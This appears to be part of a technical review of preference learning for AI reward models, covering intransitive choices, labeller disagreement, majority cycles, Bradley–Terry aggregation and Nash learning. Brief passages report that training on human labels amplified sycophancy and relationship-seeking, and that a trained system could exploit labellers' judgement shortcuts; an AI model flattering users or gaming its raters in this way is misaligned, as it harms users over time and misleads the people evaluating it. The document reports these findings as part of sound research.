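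Adding many ties slows training, so *Selective Tie Learning* keeps only a small subset. It first trains a model on the original labels, then selects the tied pairs whose scores from that model differ most. Under a Gaussian model of the ties, the paper proves that this gives the largest expected initial reduction in reliance on irrelevant features. This makes sense because a model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores the two responses equally. But a large difference may also mean that one response really is better and the pair should not have counted as a tie, in which case the method would select the developer's mistakes along with the model's.

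## Whether one person's choices are consistent

When a labeller's answers form a cycle, she may have cyclic preferences or a consistent ranking that she sometimes reports wrongly. Psychologists have tried to tell the two apart since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between small gambles.

### Why one cycle is not enough

Suppose a labeller ranks answer A above B and B above C, but picks the worse answer in 20% of her comparisons. If she compares each pair once, her answers form a cycle 16% of the time. A labeller with cyclic preferences and the same error rate gives cyclic answers 52% of the time, about three times as often. If cyclic preferences are rare, most cycles will come from labellers whose preferences are not cyclic.

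Asking the same questions again gives better evidence. The labeller with a ranking produces the same cycle both times in 1.7% of cases, while the labeller with cyclic preferences does so in 26%, fifteen times as often. Repeated questions can also be used to estimate the error rate. A person with a fixed preference changes her answer when she is wrong exactly one of the two times. If her mistakes are independent and have probability e, this happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Someone who changes 18% of her answers therefore has an error rate of 10%.

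Repetition is less useful if people simply remember their earlier answers, so experimenters put other comparisons in between.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce cycles. Each offers a chance of a prize and otherwise pays nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
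| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, where a difference of 1/24 is easy to overlook. Tversky expected some of them to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, and the better chance of winning when the gambles were far apart.

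He invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept only the eight who picked the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also picked e over a. Over five weekly sessions, each of them compared every pair 20 times. They could not answer "equal", and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity. One picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked a over e only 15% of the time. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random choices should produce cycles in both directions equally often. He judged the violations statistically significant for five participants.

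Because Tversky selected the participants, the experiment does not show how common such cycles are. He wanted to know whether he could produce them reliably, and under what conditions. In a further session with 36 other students, 13 met his selection criterion with the original gambles. Only 6 met it when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, and 8 when he reduced the differences in prize. So the cycles depend heavily on how the experimenter spaces the options.

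### Thresholds on one attribute

Tversky explained the cycles with a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. If the chances of winning differ by more than some threshold, the person picks the better chance. Otherwise, she picks the larger prize. With a threshold of 3/24, she prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but she prefers e to a because their chances differ by 4/24.

Unlike an ordinary semiorder, this rule can produce cycles. When the difference in chance is below the threshold, she chooses by prize and so takes the gamble with the worse chance. Over several such choices, the small differences she ignored eventually add up to one that she notices. Baumann's imagined labeller follows the same rule, ignoring small gaps in accuracy and preferring the clearer answer.

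One participant described this rule almost exactly when Tversky interviewed him. When asked whether the rule might make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

In a second experiment, with a task closer to labelling, 36 undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants scored on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 students whose first choices suggested a threshold, estimated each person's threshold, and built new profiles around it. In the final session, 30.7% of the triples of applicants were cyclic. The best-fitting choice probabilities without systematic cycles implied 19.9%, and the threshold rule implied 30.2%. However, the instructions came close to recommending the rule, because they told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly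 reliable.

People can also produce cycles without ignoring anything. In Tversky's additive difference model, a person compares two options on each attribute, decides how much each difference counts, and adds up the results. Suppose a difference in chance counts as the square of the number of steps between two gambles, and a difference in prize counts as 3.5 times the number of steps. Between neighbours, the prize outweighs the chance by 3.5 to 1, so the person picks the gamble with the larger prize. Between a and e, four steps apart, the chance outweighs the prize by 16 to 14, so the person picks the gamble with the better chance, and the choices form a cycle.

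One way to choose between two options is to compare them one attribute at a time and add up the differences. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method is sure to avoid cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size, in which case it gives the same result as scoring each option separately. With two attributes, the rule for counting differences must be the same for both, apart from a change of units. A labelling form that asks people to compare two answers on accuracy, then clarity, then tone may therefore encourage cycles that separate ratings would avoid.

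A person may also deliberately follow a rule that produces cyclic preferences. Butler (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, discusses people who prefer whichever option is more likely to give the better outcome. Suppose option A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. If the outcomes are independent, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Someone who applies the rule perfectly therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

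Tversky doubted that his participants were necessarily irrational. A shortcut that saves effort can give good answers in ordinary life, although an experimenter can design options that exploit it. A system trained to produce answers that labellers pick could, in principle, also find answers that exploit such shortcuts.

### Rankings that change between occasions

Someone with one fixed ranking satisfies weak stochastic transitivity as long as she chooses the option she ranks higher more often than not, so Tversky's results are evidence against a fixed ranking. But a person's ranking might change from one occasion to the next.

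*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an adviser who always meets her student at the place nearest to where the adviser is teaching. She teaches in three buildings equally often, and each building gives a different ranking of meeting places A, B and C by distance: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Over many meetings, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though she follows a consistent ranking every time.

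Regenwetter and colleagues call this a mixture model. On each occasion the person has some strict ranking, and p(x, y) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. The model allows any mixture of rankings, but it still restricts the choice probabilities:

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1

If a person makes each choice using a ranking drawn at random from a fixed mixture, the probability p(x, y) of choosing x over y must satisfy the triangle inequality, p(x, z) ≥ p(x, y) + p(y, z) − 1. The ranking places x above y and y above z with probability at least p(x, y) + p(y, z) − 1, and whenever it does, it also places x above z. With five options there are 20 such inequalities, and any choice probabilities that satisfy all of them fit some mixture of rankings.

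The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so they just satisfy the inequality. A second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. Neither condition implies the other. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy both, so a violation of either is evidence against them.

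The triangle inequality does not detect every violation of Kreps's axioms. The labeller with a just noticeable difference, who always picks C over A but tosses a coin between A and B and between B and C, has preferences that violate negative transitivity. She still passes the test because a forced choice hides her indifference. Her choice probabilities are the same as those of someone who ranks the answers C, A, B half the time and B, C, A the other half.

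### The 2011 results

Observed frequencies can violate an inequality by chance, so a statistical test is needed to judge whether a violation is too large to attribute to chance. Tversky's test used the wrong reference distribution. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant.

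Regenwetter and colleagues then tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequalities. They found that six of the eight participants violated at least one, but counted only one person's violations as significant (p = 0.01). Another person had a p-value of 0.05. The person with significant violations picked d over e all 20 times and a over d 12 times out of 20, so under the mixture model he should have picked a over e at least about 60% of the time. He did so only 25% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues suggest the result may be a false alarm, since Tversky had selected these eight people from 18.

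They also ran a new experiment with 18 students from the University of Illinois, whom they did not select for inconsistency. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of gambles. One set was Tversky's, with prizes in 2007 dollars. The gambles in another all had an expected value of $8.80. The third offered prizes such as sandwiches or film rentals. Four students' frequencies violated the inequalities in the first set and eight did in the second, but the only significant violations in either set came from one student. The third set produced none.

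The experiment also shows why counting cycles can mislead. The two data sets with significant violations contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while one without a significant violation contained 55, close to the average of 50 expected from coin tosses. Someone who is almost indifferent produces many cycles without any stable pattern. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, make a similar criticism of a study that classed 18 of its 30 participants as intransitive. They argue that the study's numerical index of intransitivity is not based on a model of choice.

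In simulations with 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that violated the model, the test detected 76.6% of the violations. It also found significant violations in four of twelve grey jays from an earlier study. But with 20 choices per pair, it could easily miss a slightly inconsistent person.

### Objections to the test

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but objects to testing only the overall frequencies. Suppose a person compares three options in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she reverses all three answers. Her choices are cyclic in every round, but her frequencies give 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is below the limit of 1, so she passes the triangle test. Detecting her cycles requires looking at the answers within each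 round.

The test also assumes that each choice comes from a new, independent draw of a ranking. Birnbaum compared the rounds in the 2011 data and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, answers tended to differ more the further apart the rounds were. This suggests that rankings drift over time. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered that Birnbaum's tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates, and reported that the data passed an established test.

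The mixture model also fails to allow for mistakes. The second adviser might always rank A above B above C, but choose wrongly 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. His choice frequencies would then violate the triangle inequality even though his preferences never change.

But errors cannot explain every violation. Suppose a person picks x over y and y over z more than half the time, but x over z less than half the time, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. As long as each error rate is below one half and does not depend on the person's current ranking, errors move every choice probability towards one half. They lower p(x, y) and p(y, z) and raise p(x, z), which makes the left side of the triangle inequality smaller. So a mixture of rankings with errors of this kind cannot explain choices among three options that violate both conditions. Tversky's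 participant who always picked d over e is an example, having picked a over d 60% of the time and a over e 25% of the time.

### Estimating errors from changed answers

Birnbaum prefers a model in which each person makes independent errors and has preferences that may be cyclic but stay fixed within a round. Asking every question twice within a round lets researchers estimate the error rates and then the share of people whose preferences are truly cyclic.

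Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, retested gambles like Tversky's. In one condition, with prizes a hundred times larger, 327 people compared each of the ten pairs twice. They changed 16% of their answers the second time, 21% for pairs of neighbouring gambles and 13% for other pairs. Birnbaum and Gutierrez's error model implies error rates between 4% and 13%, depending on the pair, and they estimated that only about 1% of people had truly cyclic preferences over the three gambles they analysed. Of the 183 people who changed at most one answer, 77% gave the same consistent ranking.

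The experiments also count against Tversky's explanation. If people considered one attribute at a time, a chance that is the same in both gambles should not affect their choice. One gamble paid $4.25 or $3.25, and the other paid $7.25 or $1.25. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that 95% of people preferred the first gamble when both had a 5% chance of the larger amount, but only 7% did when both had a 95% chance. People evidently combined the chance with the prizes. Birnbaum (2010) reports that few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder.

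Birnbaum still suspects that a few of Tversky's participants were intransitive, perhaps because two slightly different discs looked identical to them. One student in the 2011 experiment showed a similar pattern, picking a over b 90% of the time, b over c 85% and c over d 80%, but d over a 80% of the time. This exact cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds. Birnbaum calculates that a consistent person making independent choices would have at most a 0.008 probability of producing it that often. But he noticed the pattern after looking at the data, and he could have found it in any of the five possible sets of four gambles, so a fairer figure is about 0.04.

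### Later evidence

*Risky decision making* lists three studies that tried and failed to replicate Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed his data together with data from four replications and found stronger evidence of intransitivity. They also describe analyses using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. These analyses found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight participants, and against the triangle inequalities for three of the eight and about a quarter of participants in the replications.

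Ranyard and colleagues fitted a simplified additive difference model and a model with a threshold that varies at random. For two thirds of the people about whom the models made predictions, the best-fitting model predicted violations of weak stochastic transitivity. This is good evidence that some people's cycles are systematic. It is less useful for estimating how common such cycles are, because Tversky and some of the later researchers selected participants who seemed likely to be intransitive, and all the studies used gambles designed to produce cycles.

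Response times provide another kind of evidence, because people usually take longer over close decisions. *Identifying non transitive preferences* combines response times with repeated choices from two existing experiments and reports some cycles that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain. This conclusion does not depend on a particular formula for the errors, but it assumes that response times reliably indicate how close a decision was.

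Experiments that let people answer "equal" would test Kreps's axioms more directly. Regenwetter and colleagues report that a mixture of rankings with ties also fits choices made with that option. Each such ranking satisfies asymmetry and negative transitivity, so this result supports the axioms as a description of a person's preferences at one moment, even if those preferences change later.

### What repeated labels can show

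Labellers who judge chatbot answers may be less reliable than people choosing between gambles. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32% of their repeated answers, twice the rate at which Birnbaum and Gutierrez's participants changed their choices between gambles. But with only 75 repetitions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 43%, and some people may have changed their minds between sessions.

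People may sometimes change their answers deliberately. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated identical choices between gambles, sometimes immediately and sometimes after other trials. People changed their answers in both cases. When the repeat was immediate, they were unlikely to have forgotten the question or changed their tastes. Adamo and Coricelli use mouse movements to argue that some of this variation is intentional.

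A habit of picking the answer on the left can also distort the result. If a pair is shown again in the same order, the habit makes a labeller look perfectly reliable, so some repetitions should reverse the order. Tversky randomised the left and right positions in his gamble experiments, as did Regenwetter and colleagues in theirs.

To test transitivity as well as reliability, a developer needs the same labeller to compare every pair among at least three answers, several times each. Reversing a choice when shown the same pair again would be evidence against reliability, while repeatedly preferring A to B, B to C and C to A would be evidence against transitivity.

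| Result for one labeller | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| A changed answer to the same pair | An unchanging strict preference reported without error |
| A single cycle | An unchanging ranking reported without error |
| Frequencies that violate only weak stochastic transitivity | An unchanging ranking, even with random errors below 50% |
| Frequencies that violate only the triangle inequality | Changing rankings reported without error |
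| Frequencies that violate both for the same three answers | Consistent rankings, even if they change and she makes random errors below 50% |
| The same cycle within many rounds, more often than errors can explain | Consistent preferences within a round |

The last two results are evidence against consistency itself. The others are compatible with a labeller who has a consistent ranking at every moment but sometimes misreports it or changes her mind.

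A developer should be slow to reject labellers for giving cyclic answers. Suppose 1% of labellers have cyclic preferences over three answers, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated for gambles, and everyone has an error rate of 20%. Only about 13% of labellers who give the same cycle twice would then have cyclic preferences. The rest would have consistent rankings but have made the same mistakes both times.

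## Labels from many people

Kreps's axioms apply to one person's judgements, but a training set usually pools labels from many people. If one labeller prefers answer A to B and another prefers B to A, neither has violated asymmetry. A developer who fits a single score per answer to both labels treats the group as one labeller. But a group can choose inconsistently even when each of its members is consistent.

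### How often labellers agree

MultiPref, a dataset from 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how often the two experts disagreed. Jha also counted how often the experts disagreed with the crowdworkers on the 2,885 comparisons where both members of each pair agreed. A similar analysis of MT-Bench, a collection of judgements from 2023, compared the judgements of the researchers who built it with those of the experts they recruited.

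*TaP* (2025) generates preference data automatically and has people check some of it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), judges assessed aesthetic quality by comparing two items at a time.

| Dataset | Who disagreed or agreed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | two experts | different labels | 50.1% of 10,461 |
| MultiPref | experts and crowdworkers, each group unanimous | different labels | 23.6% of 2,885 |
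| MultiPref | the same | opposite winners | 9.2% of 2,885 |
| MT-Bench | researchers and recruited experts, each group unanimous | different labels | 30.5% of 246 |
| MT-Bench | the same | opposite winners | 8.5% of 246 |
| *TaP* | human labellers | same label | nearly 80% of 300 |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | each judge and the group | rank correlation | 0.78 to 0.92 |

*TaP* gives agreement rates of 60% to 75% for comparison with its own figure. These rates are hard to compare across tasks, partly because a tie option gives people another way to disagree. When people must choose one of two options, two people who pick either with equal probability agree half the time. If every pair of options splits people in the same proportion, an agreement rate of 80% means that about 89% choose the majority option, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.8.

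People also use the tie button differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one judge never called a tie and another did so 25.7% of the time, so a pooled tie label depends partly on who answered. Scores vary even more. When the judges rated single items from 1 to 5, their averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. This is a good reason to collect comparisons, which do not require people to use a rating scale in the same way.

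For many datasets, nobody can calculate an agreement rate. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes PRISM as covering 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Each participant talked to language models about topics of their own choosing and, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), rated the answers to their own messages from 1 to 100, so no two people judged the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most of the comparisons in another dataset because only one person had labelled each of them.

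### Errors and lasting disagreement

Two people can give different labels because one made a mistake or because they want different things. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement between labellers, calls the first kind of variation random and the second systematic. It traces both to the material, the task and the people. For example, unclear instructions might lead one labeller to judge helpfulness and another to judge safety. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labellers may have had no preference before they were asked for one.

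Labels from different people are evidence of lasting disagreement only when the people agree with each other less often than each agrees with herself on repeated labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged some pairs again after three days and gave the same answer 68% of the time. An error rate of 20% would produce this figure. At that rate, two people with identical preferences would also agree on only 68% of pairs, and two people with opposite preferences would agree on 32%. If different people agreed on 60% of these pairs, any two of them would have opposite preferences about 22% of the time, because 0.78 × 0.68 + 0.22 × 0.32 is about 0.6.

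By this standard, Jha's 9.2% is less striking than it looks, because errors alone could produce it. Suppose all four labellers have the same preferences and each picks the wrong answer 18% of the time. If we ignore ties, the two groups name opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs on which each group is unanimous.

Jha's two other findings are harder to attribute to errors. First, the two groups disagreed about as often when the language models were far apart in quality (51.4%) as when they were close (48.1%). If everyone shared one utility function and made random errors, people should disagree less when the gap is large. But Jha measured the gap between whole models, not between the two answers, and many of the groups' "majorities" depended on a rule for breaking ties between two people. Second, three language models acting as judges all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with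 the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. So the two groups do seem to differ, although perhaps only because the crowdworkers' labels were less erratic.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why people disagree, rather than how often, using 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets. People differed over how long an answer should be, how to format it, whether to refuse a request and which of two refusals was better. Some disagreements about creative requests came down to taste. These reasons suggest that much of the disagreement is lasting, since someone who likes short answers today will probably like them next week. However, the researchers inferred the reasons from the answers, and a plausible reason does not prove that a disagreement would recur.

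### Majority cycles

Consistent people can form an inconsistent group. Suppose three equal groups of labellers rank three answers abc, bca and cab, with the best first.

- The first and third groups prefer a to b.
- The first and second groups prefer b to c.
- The second and third groups prefer c to a.

Each majority is two thirds, and the majorities form a cycle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. The three rankings are the same as in the example of the adviser who teaches in different buildings, but here they belong to different people.

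If x ≻ y means that a majority prefers x to y, asymmetry still holds, but negative transitivity fails. Kreps's definition of indifference also becomes misleading, because a group that splits evenly counts as indifferent even if every member has a firm preference.

The triangle inequality from the mixture model also holds for a group of consistent people who report their rankings correctly, if the same mix of people judged every pair. When different people label different pairs, as they usually do, the shares can violate the inequality even though everyone is consistent.

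*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, when no pair of answers splits people evenly, some reward model agrees with every majority if and only if there are no Condorcet cycles. It also proves that any cycle contains a cycle of three answers, so a developer need only check triples. In a simulation with three answers, about 6% of the ways to divide people among the six possible rankings produced a cycle.

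The same paper proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. For example, if three labellers rank the answers at random, the majorities over any three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate triples, so the chance of a cycle is at least 43%. With 300 answers, it is above 99%. The theorem also covers answers of unequal quality, as long as the differences in quality stay within fixed limits.

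This result is little guide to how often cycles matter in practice. Real labellers agree more than random rankings do, and a cycle among 300 answers may involve three that almost everyone considers equally good. Some kinds of disagreement cannot produce cycles. Suppose an odd number of labellers differ only in how long they want an answer to be, and each prefers answers closer to her ideal length. Among any three answers, the favourite of the labeller with the middle ideal beats each of the others, because she and everyone on at least one side of her prefer it, and together they form a majority. So there can be no cycle of three answers, and therefore no cycle of any size.

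Most recent counts of cycles come from language models acting as judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), judgements of long answers to questions formed cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model's answers may come from several coherent rankings, which would produce cycles the way a group of people does. Neither result shows how common majority cycles are among human labellers.

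### How Bradley–Terry combines two groups

A single reward model can go against a majority even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose a is a short answer, b a medium one and c a long one. Sixty percent of labellers rank them abc, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them bca. A majority therefore prefers a to both b and c. But if a developer collects the same number of labels on each pair and fits a Bradley–Terry model, b gets the highest score.

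| Comparison | Share of people | Bradley–Terry's fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

This is because the loss is lowest when the model's predicted number of wins for each answer equals the actual number. Averaged over its two comparisons, b wins 70% of the time, a wins 60% and c wins 20%. If the model scored a above b, it would predict that a beats c more often than b does and that a beats b more than half the time. It would then predict more wins for a than for b, but in the data b wins more.

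This average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a long-established voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry ranks options by Borda count whenever every pair is equally common in the data. Their theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. The labeller's identity is one example, and the day of the week could be another.

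Choosing b is not obviously wrong, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank a last. But *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that if a majority ranks one answer first, a system should produce that answer, and Bradley–Terry fails this requirement here. The more awkward problem is that b's advantage depends on c, which nobody ranks first. If the developer left out c, a would win by 60% to 40%. Even with c included, a would have the highest score if the labellers compared a with b more than twice as often as they made each of the other comparisons. The same preferences can therefore produce different rankings, depending on which pairs of answers the developer shows people and how often.

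Labellers can also manipulate the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the people who rank the answers abc claimed to prefer c to b, b's average win rate would fall to 40%, c's would rise to 50%, and a would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives people this incentive. The danger seems small with paid labellers who have no stake in the result, but larger when a chatbot's users provide the labels.

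### Average utility

A developer might prefer the answer with the highest average utility to the one that wins the most comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

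Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants, and the other 20% gain ten. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 units. If the second group gained only two units, the average would be a loss of 0.4. Each user would prefer the same answer in both cases, so the labels would be identical and could not show whether mentioning the grants raises average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to rank the options by average utility.

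They also show that the problem disappears if each option's utility varies between contexts by an independent random amount, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution for every option. Bradley–Terry then ranks the options by average utility. This condition describes careless labellers fairly well, but not the students, because the grants matter much more to some of them than other topics do.

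A further difficulty is that each student's utility would have an arbitrary unit even if she chose between gambles. Her choices would therefore not show that ten of her units outweigh one unit each for four other people, and any average depends on a decision about how to compare people. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because it caters to the people with the most extreme preferences.

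### Modelling the disagreement

One response is to keep a single model that also represents how much opinions vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each answer a distribution of utilities instead of one number. One version uses a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for each answer, and the other uses a categorical distribution, with a probability for each of several fixed utility levels.

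They tested this on a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. Some labellers picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the model had no information about which criterion each labeller had used. The normal version attributed 89% of the variation in utility to the answers themselves when trained on the helpfulness labels alone, and 77% when trained on the harmlessness labels alone. On the combined data the figure fell to 53%, which showed that relevant information was missing.

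The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each reward model, trained on the combined data, scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also tried a cautious score, which is roughly the utility that an answer has a 99% chance of exceeding.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
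| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that used distributions did worse than the ordinary model until the researchers used the cautious score. Caution works well here because labellers disagree about exactly the answers a developer would want to avoid. When people disagree about politics or style, the same rule would penalize any answer that some of them strongly dislike, and so would favour bland answers.

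If the developer knows who gave each label, they can also fit a separate reward model for each group or person. In the example with short and medium answers, two models would reproduce both rankings exactly. *Hidden Consensus* lists several methods of this kind, including MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to maximize the worst-off group's reward. These methods need more labels, because each model learns from only part of the data. A chatbot that does not know who is asking must still choose one answer, and choosing by the worst-off group's reward again requires a common scale of utility.

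*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* does not require known groups. It fits several reward functions so that the share of functions favouring one answer over another matches the share of people who do. These functions can represent a majority cycle, as three with the rankings abc, bca and cab would. But the shares do not always identify the groups. If half the people rank the answers abc and half cba, every pair splits evenly, and the same happens if half rank them acb and half bca.

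Personal models also need to learn from answers that differ in ways people care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested whether four learning methods could pick up four kinds of values, such as traditional and secular ones, from PRISM's conversations. The methods struggled because the answers were too similar. Someone with traditional values cannot show them by choosing between two secular answers. The paper's dataset, Community Alignment, uses more varied answers and asks people to pick the best of four.

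*PRISM-X* (2026) reports that people in blind tests consistently preferred models trained on PRISM's labels. This is good evidence that the labels contain real preferences. It is weaker evidence that the trained models are good for users, because the training also amplified sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which people may like in a short test but which may harm them over months of use.

### Policies that no rival beats

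A developer can also drop scores and directly learn p(x, y), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers x to y. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) does this by giving each answer a list of numbers and combining two lists with a formula that changes sign when the answers swap places. The formula includes Bradley–Terry as a special case and can also represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

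With a cycle there is no best answer, so the developer needs another goal. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each produce an answer and try to have theirs preferred. It always exists if the policy may choose at random. With the three equal groups, the equilibrium policy produces a, b and c a third of the time each. A rival that always answers a would tie with a, beat b with probability 2/3 and beat c with probability 1/3, which averages to one half.

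Munos and colleagues argue that this solution reflects diverse preferences better than a reward model does. In a version of their example, 30% of people prefer y₂ to y₁, 35% prefer y₁ to y₃ and 35% prefer y₃ to y₂, and each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. Fully optimising a reward model produces a system that always answers y₁. The Nash policy gives y₁ and y₂ 35% of the time each and y₃ 30%. It also changes gradually as group sizes change, whereas the reward-based system switches abruptly between answers. The people in this example violate negative transitivity, but consistent people can produce the same kind of result, as the groups with rankings abc, bca and cab show.

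The Nash policy protects minorities only when no answer beats all the others. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that if one answer does, the only Nash policy is to give it every time. In one of the paper's examples, an answer beats three others by 53%, 52% and 51%, so narrow majorities determine everything the system says. In the example with short and medium answers, the Nash policy always gives a, which 40% of people rank last, while Bradley–Terry gives the compromise b. The Nash approach follows majority preferences more faithfully than a reward model does, but this doesn't ensure that it reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

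*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single system can find such a policy by competing with itself. The system produces several trajectories, compares them with one another and rewards each one according to the share of comparisons it wins. The reward for a given trajectory changes as the system improves, because the trajectories it is compared with improve too.

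Swamy and colleagues tested the method on three simulated groups, each with consistent preferences over three options, whose combined preferences formed a cycle. Self-play came very close to the correct mixture for various group sizes, while training with a reward model typically produced a system that always chose one option. They say that training with a reward model is similar to choosing the option that beats the most rivals. This isn't true in general, because Bradley–Terry ranks options by their average win rates. In the example with short and medium answers, it ranks b above a, although a beats both rivals.

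When Swamy and colleagues flipped some labels at random on simulated control tasks, self-play matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many labels, which reduces the effect of errors. Self-play also needs at least two answers to each question before it can score either. The experiments did not include language models.

Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise text. Their main method has the system compete with a blend of its current and original versions. Across six settings of the blend, the system won between 28% and 60% of comparisons against one trained with a reward model. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged the comparisons, and the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality. Munos and colleagues say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is superior.

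The theoretical case for Nash learning is stronger. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how far a method can fall short, in the worst case, of the highest achievable average utility. It proves that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee in the setting it studies. Training with a reward model can do much worse when the compared answers come from a different source than the reference version of the system. These results cover only the worst case, so they do not establish that Nash learning does better on typical labels.

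### The case for a single reward model

A ranking is much simpler to learn than a full set of choice probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry needs n − 1 numbers for n options, while separate probabilities for every pair need n(n − 1)/2. For 100 answers, that is 99 numbers instead of 4,950. A developer can also inspect a ranking by reading the top answers, which is harder when the best answer depends on which answer it is compared with.

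Models that allow cycles are also harder to fit. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no parametric model that can produce cycles has a concave log-likelihood. A concave log-likelihood has no local maximum below the global one, so a procedure that keeps improving the fit will reach the best fit. Concavity was a larger advantage when statisticians fitted one utility per option, because reward models are neural networks and fitting them is not a concave problem even under Bradley–Terry.

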